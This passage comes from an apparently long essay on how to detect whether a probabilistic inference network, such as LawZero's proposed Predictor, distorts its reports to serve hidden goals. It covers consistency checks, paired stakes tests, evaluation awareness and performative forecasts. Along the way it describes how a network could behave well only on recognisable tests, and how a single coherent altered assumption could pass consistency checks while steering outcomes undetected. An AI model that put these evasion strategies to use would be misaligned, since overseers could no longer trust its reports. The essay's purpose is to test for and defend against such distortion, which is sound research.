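A perfect match on a finite set of questions determines the network's behavior only on that set. If a machine had 30 alarms instead of one, there would be about a billion possible patterns of alarms. A million tests would cover about a tenth of a percent of them, and many networks would agree on all the tested patterns and differ on the rest. We can still estimate the average error on the remaining patterns fairly well from a random sample. But the sample can't include problems too large for anyone to solve exactly.

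The hidden Markov experiment shows how much can change when a problem gets larger. Agarwal and colleagues trained their networks on 20-step sequences, then tested them on longer ones. They also tried a variant with attention switched off in the top two layers.

| Average entropy error, in bits | 20 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformer | 0.000075 | 0.0125 | 0.029 |
| Without late attention | 0.0016 | 0.56 | 1.79 |

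Both networks look good at 20 steps, but at 50 the variant has failed almost completely, given that the largest possible entropy for five symbols is 2.32 bits. Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth increase in the full transformer's error as strong evidence that it learned a general step-by-step method, which is a claim about the network's internal computation.

Exact inference still takes little compute at 50 steps, however, because the work grows only in proportion to the length. The number of possible graphs grows much faster, from 29,281 on five variables to about 10^72 on 20. A network could do something equivalent to weighing every graph on five variables, but no network could do that on 20, so it must use another method or a shortcut there. Accuracy on five variables is poor evidence about that method. In *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025),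 three ways of training a GFlowNet gave similar results on graphs of five to eight nodes, but one did clearly better than the others from nine nodes up.

*Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small training loss implies accurate sampling, but the bound includes a factor for how well the training samples cover the places where the network is wrong. If training never visits some of those places, the factor is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Training can cover a small problem completely but not a large one, so a guarantee that holds on small problems may not hold on large ones. A figure in *Avoid What You Know* (2026) illustrates this risk with a GFlowNet that keeps sampling a region it already fits well and misrepresents other probable regions.

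Agreement with exact inference can't be checked on problems too large to solve exactly. This is the worst place to lack evidence about a network suspected of having goals, because a preference could influence which of many equally good approximations the network uses.

### Recognizing a test

A network may also be able to tell that small problems are tests. A network with a preference about repairs could then answer exactly on the tests and distort its answers elsewhere. There is now plenty of evidence that language models can recognize tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) cites work by Needham and colleagues in which models distinguished evaluation from deployment well above chance, even without explicit markers.

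Models usually don't mention that they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 3,000 samples from each of six models, and more than 93.9 percent of each model's samples contained no verbal sign of evaluation awareness. Yet simple classifiers could distinguish evaluation from deployment using the models' internal activations. The classifiers worked to some extent even on models that had only been through pretraining, and much better after the next stage, when models learn from example answers. A network that outputs only a number, like the Predictor, couldn't express such awareness in words at all.

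Researchers can also change this awareness by adjusting a model's activations. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the model QwQ showed awareness of being tested on 22.9 percent of a set of harmful requests. Adjusting its activations in one direction reduced this to zero, and adjusting them in the other raised it to 54.7 percent. A tester could use the same technique on an inference network, asking about the same machine with the signal for "test" strengthened and then suppressed, to see whether the reported probability changes. No change would be reassuring, provided the tester had found the signal the network actually uses.

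Some cues don't depend on the question. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, LawZero researchers Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations of eight language models at one of two sentences and asked the models which sentence was affected. All eight could answer with at least about 80 percent accuracy, and most reached 100 percent. One of the disturbances was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. Developers who use dropout apply it in training but not in deployment, so a network might detect that it is in training whatever the prompt says. The paper also cites a report by Anthropic that its recent models can distinguish training from deployment.

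These results come from language models, and an ability to recognize tests is harmless in a network that has no reason to behave differently on them. The Predictor might also lack some of the cues, since its queries are supposed to be plain statements with context. But comparison with exact inference has a cue that rewording can't remove, because every test question has an answer that somebody can compute and most questions in real use don't. A network could pass by following the rule "be exact when the problem is small", without having any concept of a test.

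### Testing on real queries

An operator could draw test queries and real queries from the same distribution by letting the network answer everything as usual, then picking some of the answers at random to check. Because the choice comes after the answer, nothing in the query could reveal whether it will be checked. If the checks find no distortion, the result applies to real use, up to sampling error.

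Most real queries have no exact answer to check against. The operator could limit the network to problems small enough to solve exactly, but then there would be little need for a network. The operator could instead check selected queries with a slow sampling method. If one such check takes 100,000 times as much computing as the network's own answer, checking one query in a thousand multiplies the total computing by about a hundred. The slow method is also only approximate on hard problems, so it can't detect a distortion smaller than its own error.

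Waiting to see what happens takes less work, but one outcome hardly distinguishes a report of 0.24 from one of 1/3. It also compares the network's report with what happened instead of with the posterior, so a network that reports the posterior accurately would look bad if its data were poor. The repair rule makes matters worse, because the operator opens up the machines that get repaired and may never learn whether the others had a fault.

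Random checks are also likely to miss rare distortions. If machines of type K are one in 100,000, a thousand checks will probably include none. The operator could check those machines more often, but would first have to suspect that type K was special.

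## What do consistency tests across related queries show?

Consistency tests compare a network's answers with one another instead of with the exact posterior, so they can be used on questions nobody can solve. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50 percent. Whatever the right figure is, the model should also give Argentina at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives less, at least one of the two answers is wrong, though the test can't show which.

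Operators can also run these tests during real use, by recording the network's answer to a real query and then asking related queries. A network that is accurate only on questions that look like tests could pass a comparison with exact answers. It would fail here, because its accurate answers to the follow-up queries would be inconsistent with the distorted answer already recorded.

Questions whose answers depend on the network's own reports are an exception. For example, whether a machine will be running tomorrow depends on the repair that a report triggers. Fluri and colleagues say their framework doesn't fit such predictions as it stands.

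### The rules

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability, so each law can be used as a test. The right-hand column shows that the correct alarm network passes these tests.

| Check | Rule | Alarm machine |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(X) + P(not X) = 1 | After an alarm, 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 |
| Conjunction bounds | P(X and Y) is at most the smaller of P(X) and P(Y), and at least P(X) + P(Y) − 1 | "Fault and alarm" has probability 0.09, below 0.1 and 0.27 |
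| Product rule | P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) | 0.27 × 1/3 = 0.09 |
| Total probability | P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X) + P(not X) × P(Y given not X) | 0.27 = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 |
| Paraphrase invariance | P(X) = P(X′) if X and X′ mean the same | "Has a fault" and "is faulty" both get 0.1 |
| Martingale property | P(X) today = the expected value of P(X) after new evidence | 0.1 = 0.27 × 1/3 + 0.73 × 0.014 |

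The martingale property is the law of total probability applied over time, and simulation-based calibration relies on the same identity. The network's current probability of a fault should equal the average of the probabilities it would give after the alarm sounds and after it stays silent, weighted by the probability it assigns to each outcome. If that average is lower than the current probability, the current probability should already be lower.

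### Dutch books and arbitrage scores

Suppose that after an alarm the network reports a probability of 0.24 for "there is a fault" and 2/3 for "there is no fault". Treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. A bettor can buy both tickets for about $0.91 and is certain to collect $1. A set of bets that guarantees the seller a loss is called a Dutch book. One is possible exactly when the prices are incoherent, which is the classic argument for keeping probabilities coherent. The argument covers only guaranteed losses. Someone who sells tickets at coherent but wrong prices will lose money on average, even though no Dutch book can be made against them.

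Real networks are never perfectly coherent, so it helps to know by how much they fail. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use the largest profit a trader could guarantee. The trader may move each reported probability to a new value. Moving the probability of a statement from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) if the statement turns out true and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it turns out false. For a statement with reported probability a, whose negation has reported probability b, the best guaranteed profit is

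V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

and this is zero only if a + b = 1. With reports of 0.24 and 2/3, the trader moves them to 0.284 and 0.716 and earns 0.0107 whether or not there is a fault.

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the score is at least 0.01, about what a forecaster gets for assigning probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 to a statement and its negation. By this standard, the alarm network barely fails. If it reported 0.249 instead of 0.24, it would score 0.0087 and pass, but the operator still wouldn't order the repair. So a tolerance wide enough for ordinary noise can let through an error that changes a decision.

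### How coherent are existing systems?

Even systems that are much better than people at a task can give inconsistent answers about it. Fluri and colleagues tested the chess engine Leela Chess Zero on 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. In 0.6 percent of them, doing so changed Leela's evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, by more than 0.25. A search algorithm that looked for bad cases found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling. Nobody suspects Leela of preferring one board orientation to another, so inconsistency by itself is poor evidence of a goal.

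Language models failed much more often. GPT-4 had violation scores above 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 10.9 percent of negation pairs and 58.8 percent of Bayes' rule tests. When Fluri and colleagues told it to also consider the opposite question, its negation failures fell to 2.9 percent, but its paraphrase failures rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent and it did no better on Bayes' rule.

Paleka and colleagues found the same problem when they tried a more systematic repair, a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini related questions and replaces its answers with the trader's consistent ones. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used to build it, but it did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. These models are from 2023 and 2024, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones. A network can learn to pass particular checks without acquiring a coherent picture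 of the world, and that lesson about training is likely to hold for longer.

They also asked whether coherent forecasters are more accurate, as measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. A correlation of 1 would mean inconsistency and forecasting error rise together perfectly.

| Correlation with forecasting error | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news |
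|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The combined arbitrage score predicts forecasting error only slightly better than a general knowledge test does. As Paleka and colleagues acknowledge, much of the correlation may reflect that better models are better at both consistency and forecasting. A forecaster that knows nothing can also pass some checks. If it answers 50 percent to every question, it passes negation, paraphrase and total probability, and on the alarm problem it would lead the operator to repair every machine. It would fail the product rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

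Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property. They give the example of a drug trial with results from 50 of its 100 patients. A language model could predict the next patient's result directly, or first invent results for some of the missing patients and then predict. Invented patients add no information, so the two predictions should agree on average. In experiments with simple synthetic data, models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated the property in some settings. It held while the models invented only a few data points, but their predictions drifted as they invented more, so a shorter test would have missed the violation.

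### A coherent network that never orders a repair

Suppose a network silently uses a fault prior of 0.05 instead of 0.1 and otherwise applies Bayes' rule perfectly. The middle column of this table gives its answers.

| Probability of | Exact | Lower fault prior | Lower fault prior, more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| An alarm if there is no fault | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.237 |
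| An alarm overall | 0.27 | 0.235 | 0.27 |
| A fault after an alarm | 0.333 | 0.191 | 0.167 |
| A fault after silence | 0.014 | 0.0065 | 0.0068 |

This network passes every test in the previous list. For example, 0.235 × 0.191 + 0.765 × 0.0065 is 0.05, as the martingale property requires. Its arbitrage score is zero on any set of questions. But its highest report is 0.191, so the operator never orders a repair.

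The example generalizes. Let s be a complete description of how things might be, and let g be any function that gives each s a positive weight. Then

P′(s) = g(s) P(s) / Σ g(t) P(t)

is a set of positive numbers that sum to one, which is all that the laws of probability require. Halving the fault prior corresponds to a weight of 1 on every state without a fault and 0.474 on every state with one. The converse also holds. Any coherent distribution that agrees with the posterior about what is possible equals the posterior reweighted by some g, namely P′/P. Consistency tests alone therefore cannot exclude a single one of these distributions, including those whose weights favor a particular outcome.

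The theory behind the martingale test has the same limit. Falck and colleagues use a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, which implies that a model whose predictions don't depend on the order of the data behaves like Bayesian inference from some prior. The theorem doesn't specify that prior, and a preference could be hidden in it.

### Adding data to the comparison

What distinguishes the tilted network from the correct one is that its answers disagree with the facts. Richardson (2022), in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, shows that this too is a kind of inconsistency. He considers a collection of probability claims, which may conflict, and defines its inconsistency as the smallest total mismatch with any single joint distribution μ:

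inconsistency = min over μ of Σ β × KL(μ‖p)

Here p is one of the claims, β is the confidence in it, and the sum covers all the claims. If one claim is that a fault has probability q and the other is that there certainly is a fault, the inconsistency is −ln q, which is the penalty used to train the alarm network. With full confidence in a whole set of records, the inconsistency is the average training penalty minus a constant that depends only on the data. Ordinary training therefore tests how consistent a network is with trusted data.

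The network with the lower fault prior is consistent with itself, but its inconsistency with records of which machines had faults is about 0.021 nats per machine. If the records show only which alarms sounded, the inconsistency drops to 0.003 nats, which comes from the network predicting alarms on 23.5 percent of machines when they sound on 27 percent. The network in the last column of the table has no inconsistency with the alarm records, because it treats more of the alarms as false and so predicts the right number overall, but it still reports too few faults. Richardson proves that when the data show only some of the variables, the inconsistency depends only on the probability given to the observed variables, so alarm records can't reveal this network's error, however many there are.

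That is a difficulty for the Scientist AI, most of whose training data would record what people said and leave the truth of their claims unobserved. Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether the Predictor's answers about "X is true" fit its answers about "someone said X". Suppose that a technician writes "fault" in the log for 80 percent of faulty machines and 10 percent of sound ones. The probability of such an entry is then

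0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17

while the probability of a fault is 0.1. A Predictor that gave 0.17 for both would be treating "there is a fault" as if it meant "somebody will say there is a fault". Bengio and colleagues also suggest testing paraphrases, translations, entailments and contradictions, especially in subjects where the training data contain mostly reported claims. They propose these as checks on whether statements keep their intended meaning, and leave the experiments to future work.

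A second source, the technician's log, makes the tilt harder to maintain. If the alarm and the technician err independently, both indicate a fault on 9 percent of machines. A network with a fault prior of 0.05 can account for the excess alarms with a higher false-alarm rate and for the excess log entries with a higher technician error rate. But if it treats their errors as independent, it can't predict that both will indicate a fault on more than 7.8 percent of machines, whatever error rates it uses. To match the data, its model must also include a tendency for the alarm and the technician to be wrong about the same machines, and a tester can query the network about that directly.

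### What concealment costs

Consistency tests are most useful against a distortion that affects only some answers. Suppose a network reports the exact probabilities except that it gives 0.24 for "there is a fault" after an alarm. To pass the negation check, it must raise "there is no fault" to 0.76. To satisfy the product rule, it must lower "fault and alarm" from 0.09 to 0.065. Total probability then requires an overall fault rate of 0.075 instead of 0.1, and the chance that a faulty machine sounds its alarm must fall from 0.9 to 0.87. Each correction affects further queries about maintenance records, spare parts and the reliability of alarms. If the network leaves any of those answers unchanged, a tester who asks the right questions can find the mismatch.

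One of Richardson's lemmas shows that adding claims to a collection, or increasing the confidence in them, can never reduce its inconsistency. More queries therefore can't make an incomplete cover story more consistent, and may make it less so. The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, so it has to reach compatible answers separately each time.

Bengio and colleagues rely partly on this difficulty. They expect that a Predictor that stayed coherent while steering towards harm would generally conflict with the constraints on paraphrase, entailment and contradiction that training enforces. To illustrate how unlikely such coordination would be, they consider a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Serious harm might require 100 wrong safety judgments for each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 0.01, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

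The argument is strong if the network would have to distort each answer separately, but much weaker if all the wrong answers follow from one altered assumption. The network with the lower fault prior computes every answer correctly from a wrong starting point, so the ten-thousandth coherent answer is no harder to produce than the first. In the chatbot example, one assumption such as "gradual influence rarely harms people" might cause all 10,000 errors. Their joint probability would then be the probability of that assumption, which could be as high as 0.01. Bengio and colleagues say that their figure is only an illustration and that their theorem does not assume independence. They also include the case where a network gives too much weight to a hidden malicious agent as an explanation of the data, but the coordination in that case could come from that one error.

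Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests could help detect lies, because they assume it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. This seems right for a person who makes up answers one at a time. It is less clear for a network that derives all its answers from one internal model, because the better it is at deriving them, the more reliably it will apply an altered assumption in every related answer.

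An altered assumption can still make the network's answers less accurate. Lowering the prior probability of a fault distorts every answer that depends on faults, including answers about machines that somebody will open. The loss of accuracy is large when the assumption affects many things people can observe, or when several independent sources report on the same fact, and small when the assumption is narrow or concerns something the data don't settle.

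One such assumption is "Machines of type K rarely have faults." It is coherent and affects only a few queries, and the low fault estimates it produces keep the operator from opening the machines that would refute it. Asking more questions about type K would only produce more answers that agree with each other. To expose the error, the operator would have to open some type K machines regardless of what the network reports.

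## How can random error be told apart from distortion that serves an outcome?

Suppose the operator opens some type K machines regardless of the network's reports and finds more faults than the network predicted. The network's errors have prevented repairs, but the cause may be bad training records rather than the prospect of a repair. Errors that mostly go one way always favor some outcome, so their direction isn't enough to show that the network has a goal.

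Outcome-directed distortion is error whose direction depends on what the report would cause, with the evidence held fixed. It is convenient to measure error in log-odds:

error = ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(p / (1 − p))

where q is the report and p is the exact posterior. Reporting 0.24 instead of 1/3 is an error of −0.46. Random errors average out to zero. A bias has some other average, but that average stays the same when the operator puts the answers to a different use. With outcome-directed distortion, it changes.

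### Same evidence, different stakes

An investigator can test for distortion that serves an outcome by asking the network about the same machine twice, changing only the description of what the answer will trigger. The network must be able to take such a description as input, which the original alarm network could not. The table shows what four networks might report after an alarm, when the correct answer is 1/3 under every repair rule.

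| Operator repairs if the report is | Honest network | Network that prevents repairs | Network that causes repairs | Network with the lower fault prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.24 | 0.333 | 0.191 |
| above 0.30 | 0.333 | 0.29 | 0.333 | 0.191 |
| above 0.40 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.41 | 0.191 |
| below 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.24 | 0.191 |

When the threshold moves from 0.25 to 0.30, the network that prevents repairs keeps its answer just below it, and it returns to the correct answer once that answer no longer leads to a repair. The network with the lower fault prior, which is the coherent but wrong one from the previous section, prevents every repair under the first rule. But it gives the same answer under all four rules, and under the last rule its error causes a repair. The test correctly shows that this network isn't adjusting its answers to their effects.

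For each pair, the investigator subtracts one answer's log-odds from the other's. The exact posterior is the same for both, so it cancels out, along with any bias that doesn't depend on how people use the answer. The test therefore works even on questions that nobody can answer exactly. With real queries, the investigator may have to pair two different machines, which should match in difficulty as well as in evidence. If the expensive machines were also more complicated, ordinary mistakes about complicated machines would look like a response to the stakes.

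A new description can also change the evidence by accident. An operator who repairs only above 0.40 may own machines that rarely break, so a lower estimate could be justified. Stating that a coin toss determined the rule removes that clue. Merely mentioning 0.40 might also pull the report upwards. A placebo rule can check for this, such as one that puts reports above 0.40 in a blue folder and has no other effect. A goal about repairs should affect the reports under the repair rule but not under the folder rule.

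Bengio and colleagues set a closely related requirement for the Predictor. It must be able to answer queries that include a hypothetical report of its own, such as "the deployed answer is 0.24". Adding this report may change its estimates of later events but not of earlier ones. The fault existed before the report, so the Predictor should give the fault the same probability whether the hypothetical report is 0.24 or 0.41.

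A network that recognizes the test might behave well only during the test. The operator can avoid this by randomizing the rule in normal operation. For each machine, the operator can toss a coin to choose the threshold that actually applies and include it in the query. Moving the threshold is much cheaper than reversing the rule, which would leave the machines most likely to be faulty without repairs.

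### How many pairs does it take?

Let δ be the average difference within pairs that the investigator wants to detect, and σ the standard deviation of those differences. The number of pairs needed is about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. If σ is 0.5 and δ is 0.05, then n is 784 pairs. Detecting a difference of 0.46, which is enough to prevent the repair in the example, would take only about ten pairs.

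A tilt of 0.05 is small, but near the threshold it moves a probability by about 0.01, which is enough to change the decision about a machine whose correct probability is 0.255. A network that distorts its answers only when this changes a decision would not alter a report of 0.014, which is far below the threshold, so pairs close to the threshold are the most informative.

Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the difference is zero. With 784 pairs and an observed average of zero, the 95 percent confidence interval still runs from −0.035 to 0.035. The test can therefore support the limited claim that any tilt on queries like these is probably smaller than 0.035.

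These figures assume that the tilt affects every pair. If it affects only a fraction p of queries, the chance of missing it in n random queries is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent at about n = 3/p. To be 95 percent sure of including a type K machine, the investigator needs about 300 queries if one machine in 100 is type K, and about 300,000 if one in 100,000 is.

A single type K pair in the sample is also not enough to reveal the distortion, because its shift of 0.46 is smaller than the ordinary spread of 0.5. If only one pair in a hundred has that shift, the average difference is 0.0046, and detecting it takes about 93,000 pairs. An investigator who already suspected type K could detect the shift with ten pairs of that type.

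### When nobody knows the goal

An investigator who doesn't know what the network might favor can test many possible outcomes, but each test adds a chance of a false alarm. Even if the network has no goals, a thousand tests at the 5 percent level will produce about 50 positive results, so it would be a mistake to report the most striking one as a discovery.

The simplest correction divides the 5 percent among the tests. With a thousand outcomes, the 1.96 in the formula becomes about 4.06 and the number of pairs rises from 784 to about 2,400. With a million outcomes, the number of pairs is still only about 4,000. Or the investigator can search one set of answers for suspicious patterns and then test the best candidate on new answers at the ordinary 5 percent level.

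Choosing which outcomes to test is therefore a bigger problem than the number of tests. A low fault estimate might serve the operator's budget, help a rival supplier, or cause a delay that won't matter until next year. To test each outcome, the investigator needs pairs of cases in which the answer affects that outcome differently. If the investigator never varies an outcome, statistical correction can't make up for the omission.

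### Patterns that need no goal

Skewed data can make a model's errors seem to depend on what is at stake. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes an example from Caruana and colleagues, in which a model predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Their risk in the records was lower because doctors had treated them more aggressively, so treating them less aggressively because of the prediction would have been harmful. Across patients, the model underestimated danger where it mattered most, but its prediction for a given patient would not have depended on what a doctor planned to do with it. Retraining on data from randomly chosen cases, including ones that people would normally treat differently, should remove this kind of error.

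An asymmetric loss produces a more regular pattern. The doubled penalty for missed faults, described earlier, adds 0.69 to the log-odds of a fault in every answer, and retraining with equal weights removes the shift.

Regularization is a penalty that discourages extreme solutions, and it often pulls probabilities towards 1/2. If it shrinks all log-odds by a tenth, a machine whose correct fault probability is 0.23 gets 0.252, and the operator repairs it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that regularized scoring rules are improper, meaning they no longer reward honest reports even when a forecast has no influence on events. Starting a network with all its log-odds near zero has a similar effect early in training. Bengio and colleagues welcome this because it makes the network less likely to give a harm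 a dangerously low probability. To test whether regularization or initialization caused an error, investigators can vary the regularization strength or train for longer, and check whether the error changes as expected.

The paired test cancels all three errors because they are the same in both halves of a pair. Biases copied from human text are harder to rule out. Technicians who earn money from repairs may exaggerate faults, and a network that learned from their reports could raise its estimates whenever a query mentions that a repair is at stake. Its answers would then depend on the stakes even though the network was not trying to bring about repairs.

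One way to separate imitation from pursuit is to make the outcome depend on the network's answer through a rule that no human text would have covered. For example, the operator could repair a machine only if the second decimal digit of the report is even. A network that has copied technicians' habits would have no habit to apply, while a network that pursues repairs could get a repair by changing its report by 0.01, with almost no loss of accuracy. If undistorted reports have an even digit half the time, about 194 queries give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 60 percent. The test works only on a network that can understand the rule and act on it in one pass, so a negative result from a weak network is little evidence that it doesn't pursue repairs.

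### Forecasts that change what they forecast

So far, the correct answer has been independent of the report. Many questions aren't like that. When a newspaper predicts a bank run, its readers may withdraw their money and cause one. Researchers call this performative prediction, and Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a forecast p makes the true probability of a run

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

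Suppose a forecast of the probability that a bank will fail affects whether it fails. A forecast of 0.1 makes the true probability 0.1, a forecast of 0.6 makes it 0.6, and a forecast of 0.9 makes it 0.9. These self-fulfilling forecasts are called fixed points. All three are accurate, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the one most likely to leave the bank standing. A forecaster with a preference about the outcome could choose among them without making an error.

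A desire for accuracy is harmless when the answer is already settled, but it can become a goal about the world when the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose a forecast p makes the true probability of an event 0.24 + 0.2p. The only forecast that matches the probability it produces is 0.3, which has an expected squared error of 0.210. A forecast of 0.233 is wrong, since it makes the true probability 0.287, but its expected squared error is only 0.207 because it makes the event less likely and the outcome easier to predict.

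Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this can happen under any strictly proper scoring rule, which is a rule that gives the best expected score only to the true probability when forecasts don't influence the outcome. For every such rule, there are situations where the best-scoring forecast is not a fixed point even though exactly one exists. They also simulated randomly generated problems with five outcomes. In the 948 runs that finished, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

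The theory of scoring rules mostly assumes that forecasters cannot influence the events they predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper in which McCarthy made this assumption explicit. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and constructed a class of rules that does deter it in his model. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for questions with two outcomes, some rules can bring the best-scoring report as close to accurate as desired, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. But these rules penalize the same error vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can bring the best-scoring report as close to accurate as desired.

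Changing how training uses the score works better. If each training step treats the current outcome probabilities as fixed, the forecaster is not rewarded for making events more predictable, and under suitable conditions training ends at a fixed point. In the bank example, repeatedly setting the forecast to the probability that the last forecast produced leads to 0.1 from any starting value below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any above it. An arbitrary starting value can therefore determine whether a bank run is likely, even though nothing in the process favors one, so a large effect on the world does not prove that the forecaster has a goal.

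LawZero wants to keep the choice between fixed points out of the network. The Predictor would estimate the probability of a run for each forecast that the newspaper might publish, and the surrounding software would choose a consistent forecast by a rule that people can inspect. Bengio and colleagues allow the software to choose the safer one, while Fornasiere and colleagues suggest the one that commits least about the future. The Predictor could still influence the choice through distorted estimates of what each forecast would cause, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions remains an open problem. Bengio and colleagues propose creating small situations where forecasts affect events and adding the results to the training data. Publishing randomly chosen forecasts in some of these situations would also let a tester compare the Predictor's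 estimates with what each forecast actually caused.

Self-fulfilling forecasts also allow another kind of paired test. Bengio and colleagues imagine a counter that moves up or down by one at each step. The probability of moving up equals the Predictor's report, provided the report is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every report in that range is accurate. A Predictor that is indifferent between each future and its mirror image, with up and down swapped, must push up at −3 exactly as strongly as it pushes down at 3. One that steers the counter towards 5 would push up at both and fail, but one that steers towards 0 would pass, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues do not consider this a practical black-box test, since real questions rarely have such an obvious mirror image. Errors that serve no outcome can also break the symmetry.

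### Incentives that training can reveal

Krueger and colleagues built what they call unit tests, tiny problems that show whether a learning algorithm exploits its influence on its own future data. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other at the next step. The learner can therefore make its later predictions easier by scoring worse now, although its designers want it only to predict well.

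Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent passed this test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with altered copies of the best. The loss function was unchanged, but the learners now often failed, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. A learner that happened to make its own data easier scored better, so the selection step copied it.

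In the second test, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self or defect. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. The learner is supposed to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should defect. Population-based training again often produced cooperation.

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also failed in three of five runs, with no selection step and no weight on future rewards. In those runs it cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time. The learner usually repeated its previous action, so it usually cooperated just after having cooperated, when rewards were higher whichever action it took. Its estimates wrongly attributed those higher rewards to the current action. This error in estimating immediate rewards produced behavior that looks like an investment in future ones.

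Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This brought the results of both tests close to normal, though cooperation still reached 20 percent with small populations and very frequent replacement. The same remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training but also caused more change in the users' interests and the mix of users. This extra change appeared only in learners with accuracy above 60 percent, so a test on weak learners would have missed it.

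These learners were very small, and the experiments tested training methods rather than the goals of a finished network. They still show that a loss function that rewards honest predictions is not enough if another part of the process selects networks by outcomes. Bengio and colleagues rule out such selection by choosing between versions of the Predictor only on fixed data and never letting deployment outcomes influence the choice of future Predictors. Developers may find this rule hard to follow, because they would naturally keep the versions that worked well in practice.

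### Reaching an unlikely outcome

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to be sure of intention, but they propose a statistical sign of it, which is that a system reliably brings about an outcome that behavior not aimed at it would almost never produce. They compare such an outcome to a needle in a haystack, which nobody finds reliably without some signal that they are getting closer.

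Whether an outcome counts as unlikely depends on which answers are treated as "unaimed". The comparison should be with an honest reporter that makes ordinary mistakes, rather than with random answers. Random answers would almost never forecast accurately, but an honest Predictor does so reliably, so an outcome that would be unlikely from random answers is not necessarily one the network aimed at.

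Ordinary mistakes can also look coordinated. Suppose 20 machines have fault probabilities close to the repair threshold of 0.25, and the network's reports all fall just below it, so none of the machines is repaired. If each report were independently and equally likely to fall on either side, this would happen about once in a million times. But one shared error could cause the whole pattern, as in the chatbot example.

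Randomizing the stakes solves this problem. For each machine, a coin toss determines whether the operator repairs above 0.25 or below it, and the query states which rule applies. A network that ignores the rule has a one-in-two chance of preventing each repair, whatever its errors and however closely they are related. Its chance of preventing all 20 is therefore about one in a million. The tester must name the outcome in advance, though, because every sequence of 20 repairs and non-repairs is equally improbable.

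With that change, the proposed sign is strong evidence that a network's answers respond to their effects, although copied human habits could still explain some of it. The absence of the sign is much weaker evidence that the network has no goals. A preference for something that usually happens anyway, such as leaving silent machines alone, would rarely produce an improbable outcome. A goal that takes only one false report to achieve would not produce the sign either, because a single report on the wrong side of the threshold looks like an ordinary mistake.

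## Can a known inference algorithm be found inside the network?

When a false report looks like an ordinary mistake from outside, the computation inside the network might still show whether a preference produced it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out that computation from a network's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. If investigators found that a standard inference procedure produces all of a network's answers, no behavior would be left for a goal to explain.

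Finding a known inference algorithm inside the network would be positive evidence that it has no goals, whereas a behavioral test can support that conclusion only by failing to find a distortion. It could also cover more cases than comparing the network's answers with exact ones on small problems, because a procedure that treats every input the same way also determines the answers to untested questions.

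### What a filter looks like

Suppose the machine runs for several hours without repair. In each hour the alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if there is a fault and 0.2 if there is none, and between hours a sound machine develops a fault with probability 0.02. Bayesian filtering keeps track of one number, the current probability b of a fault. When a signal x arrives, the filter computes

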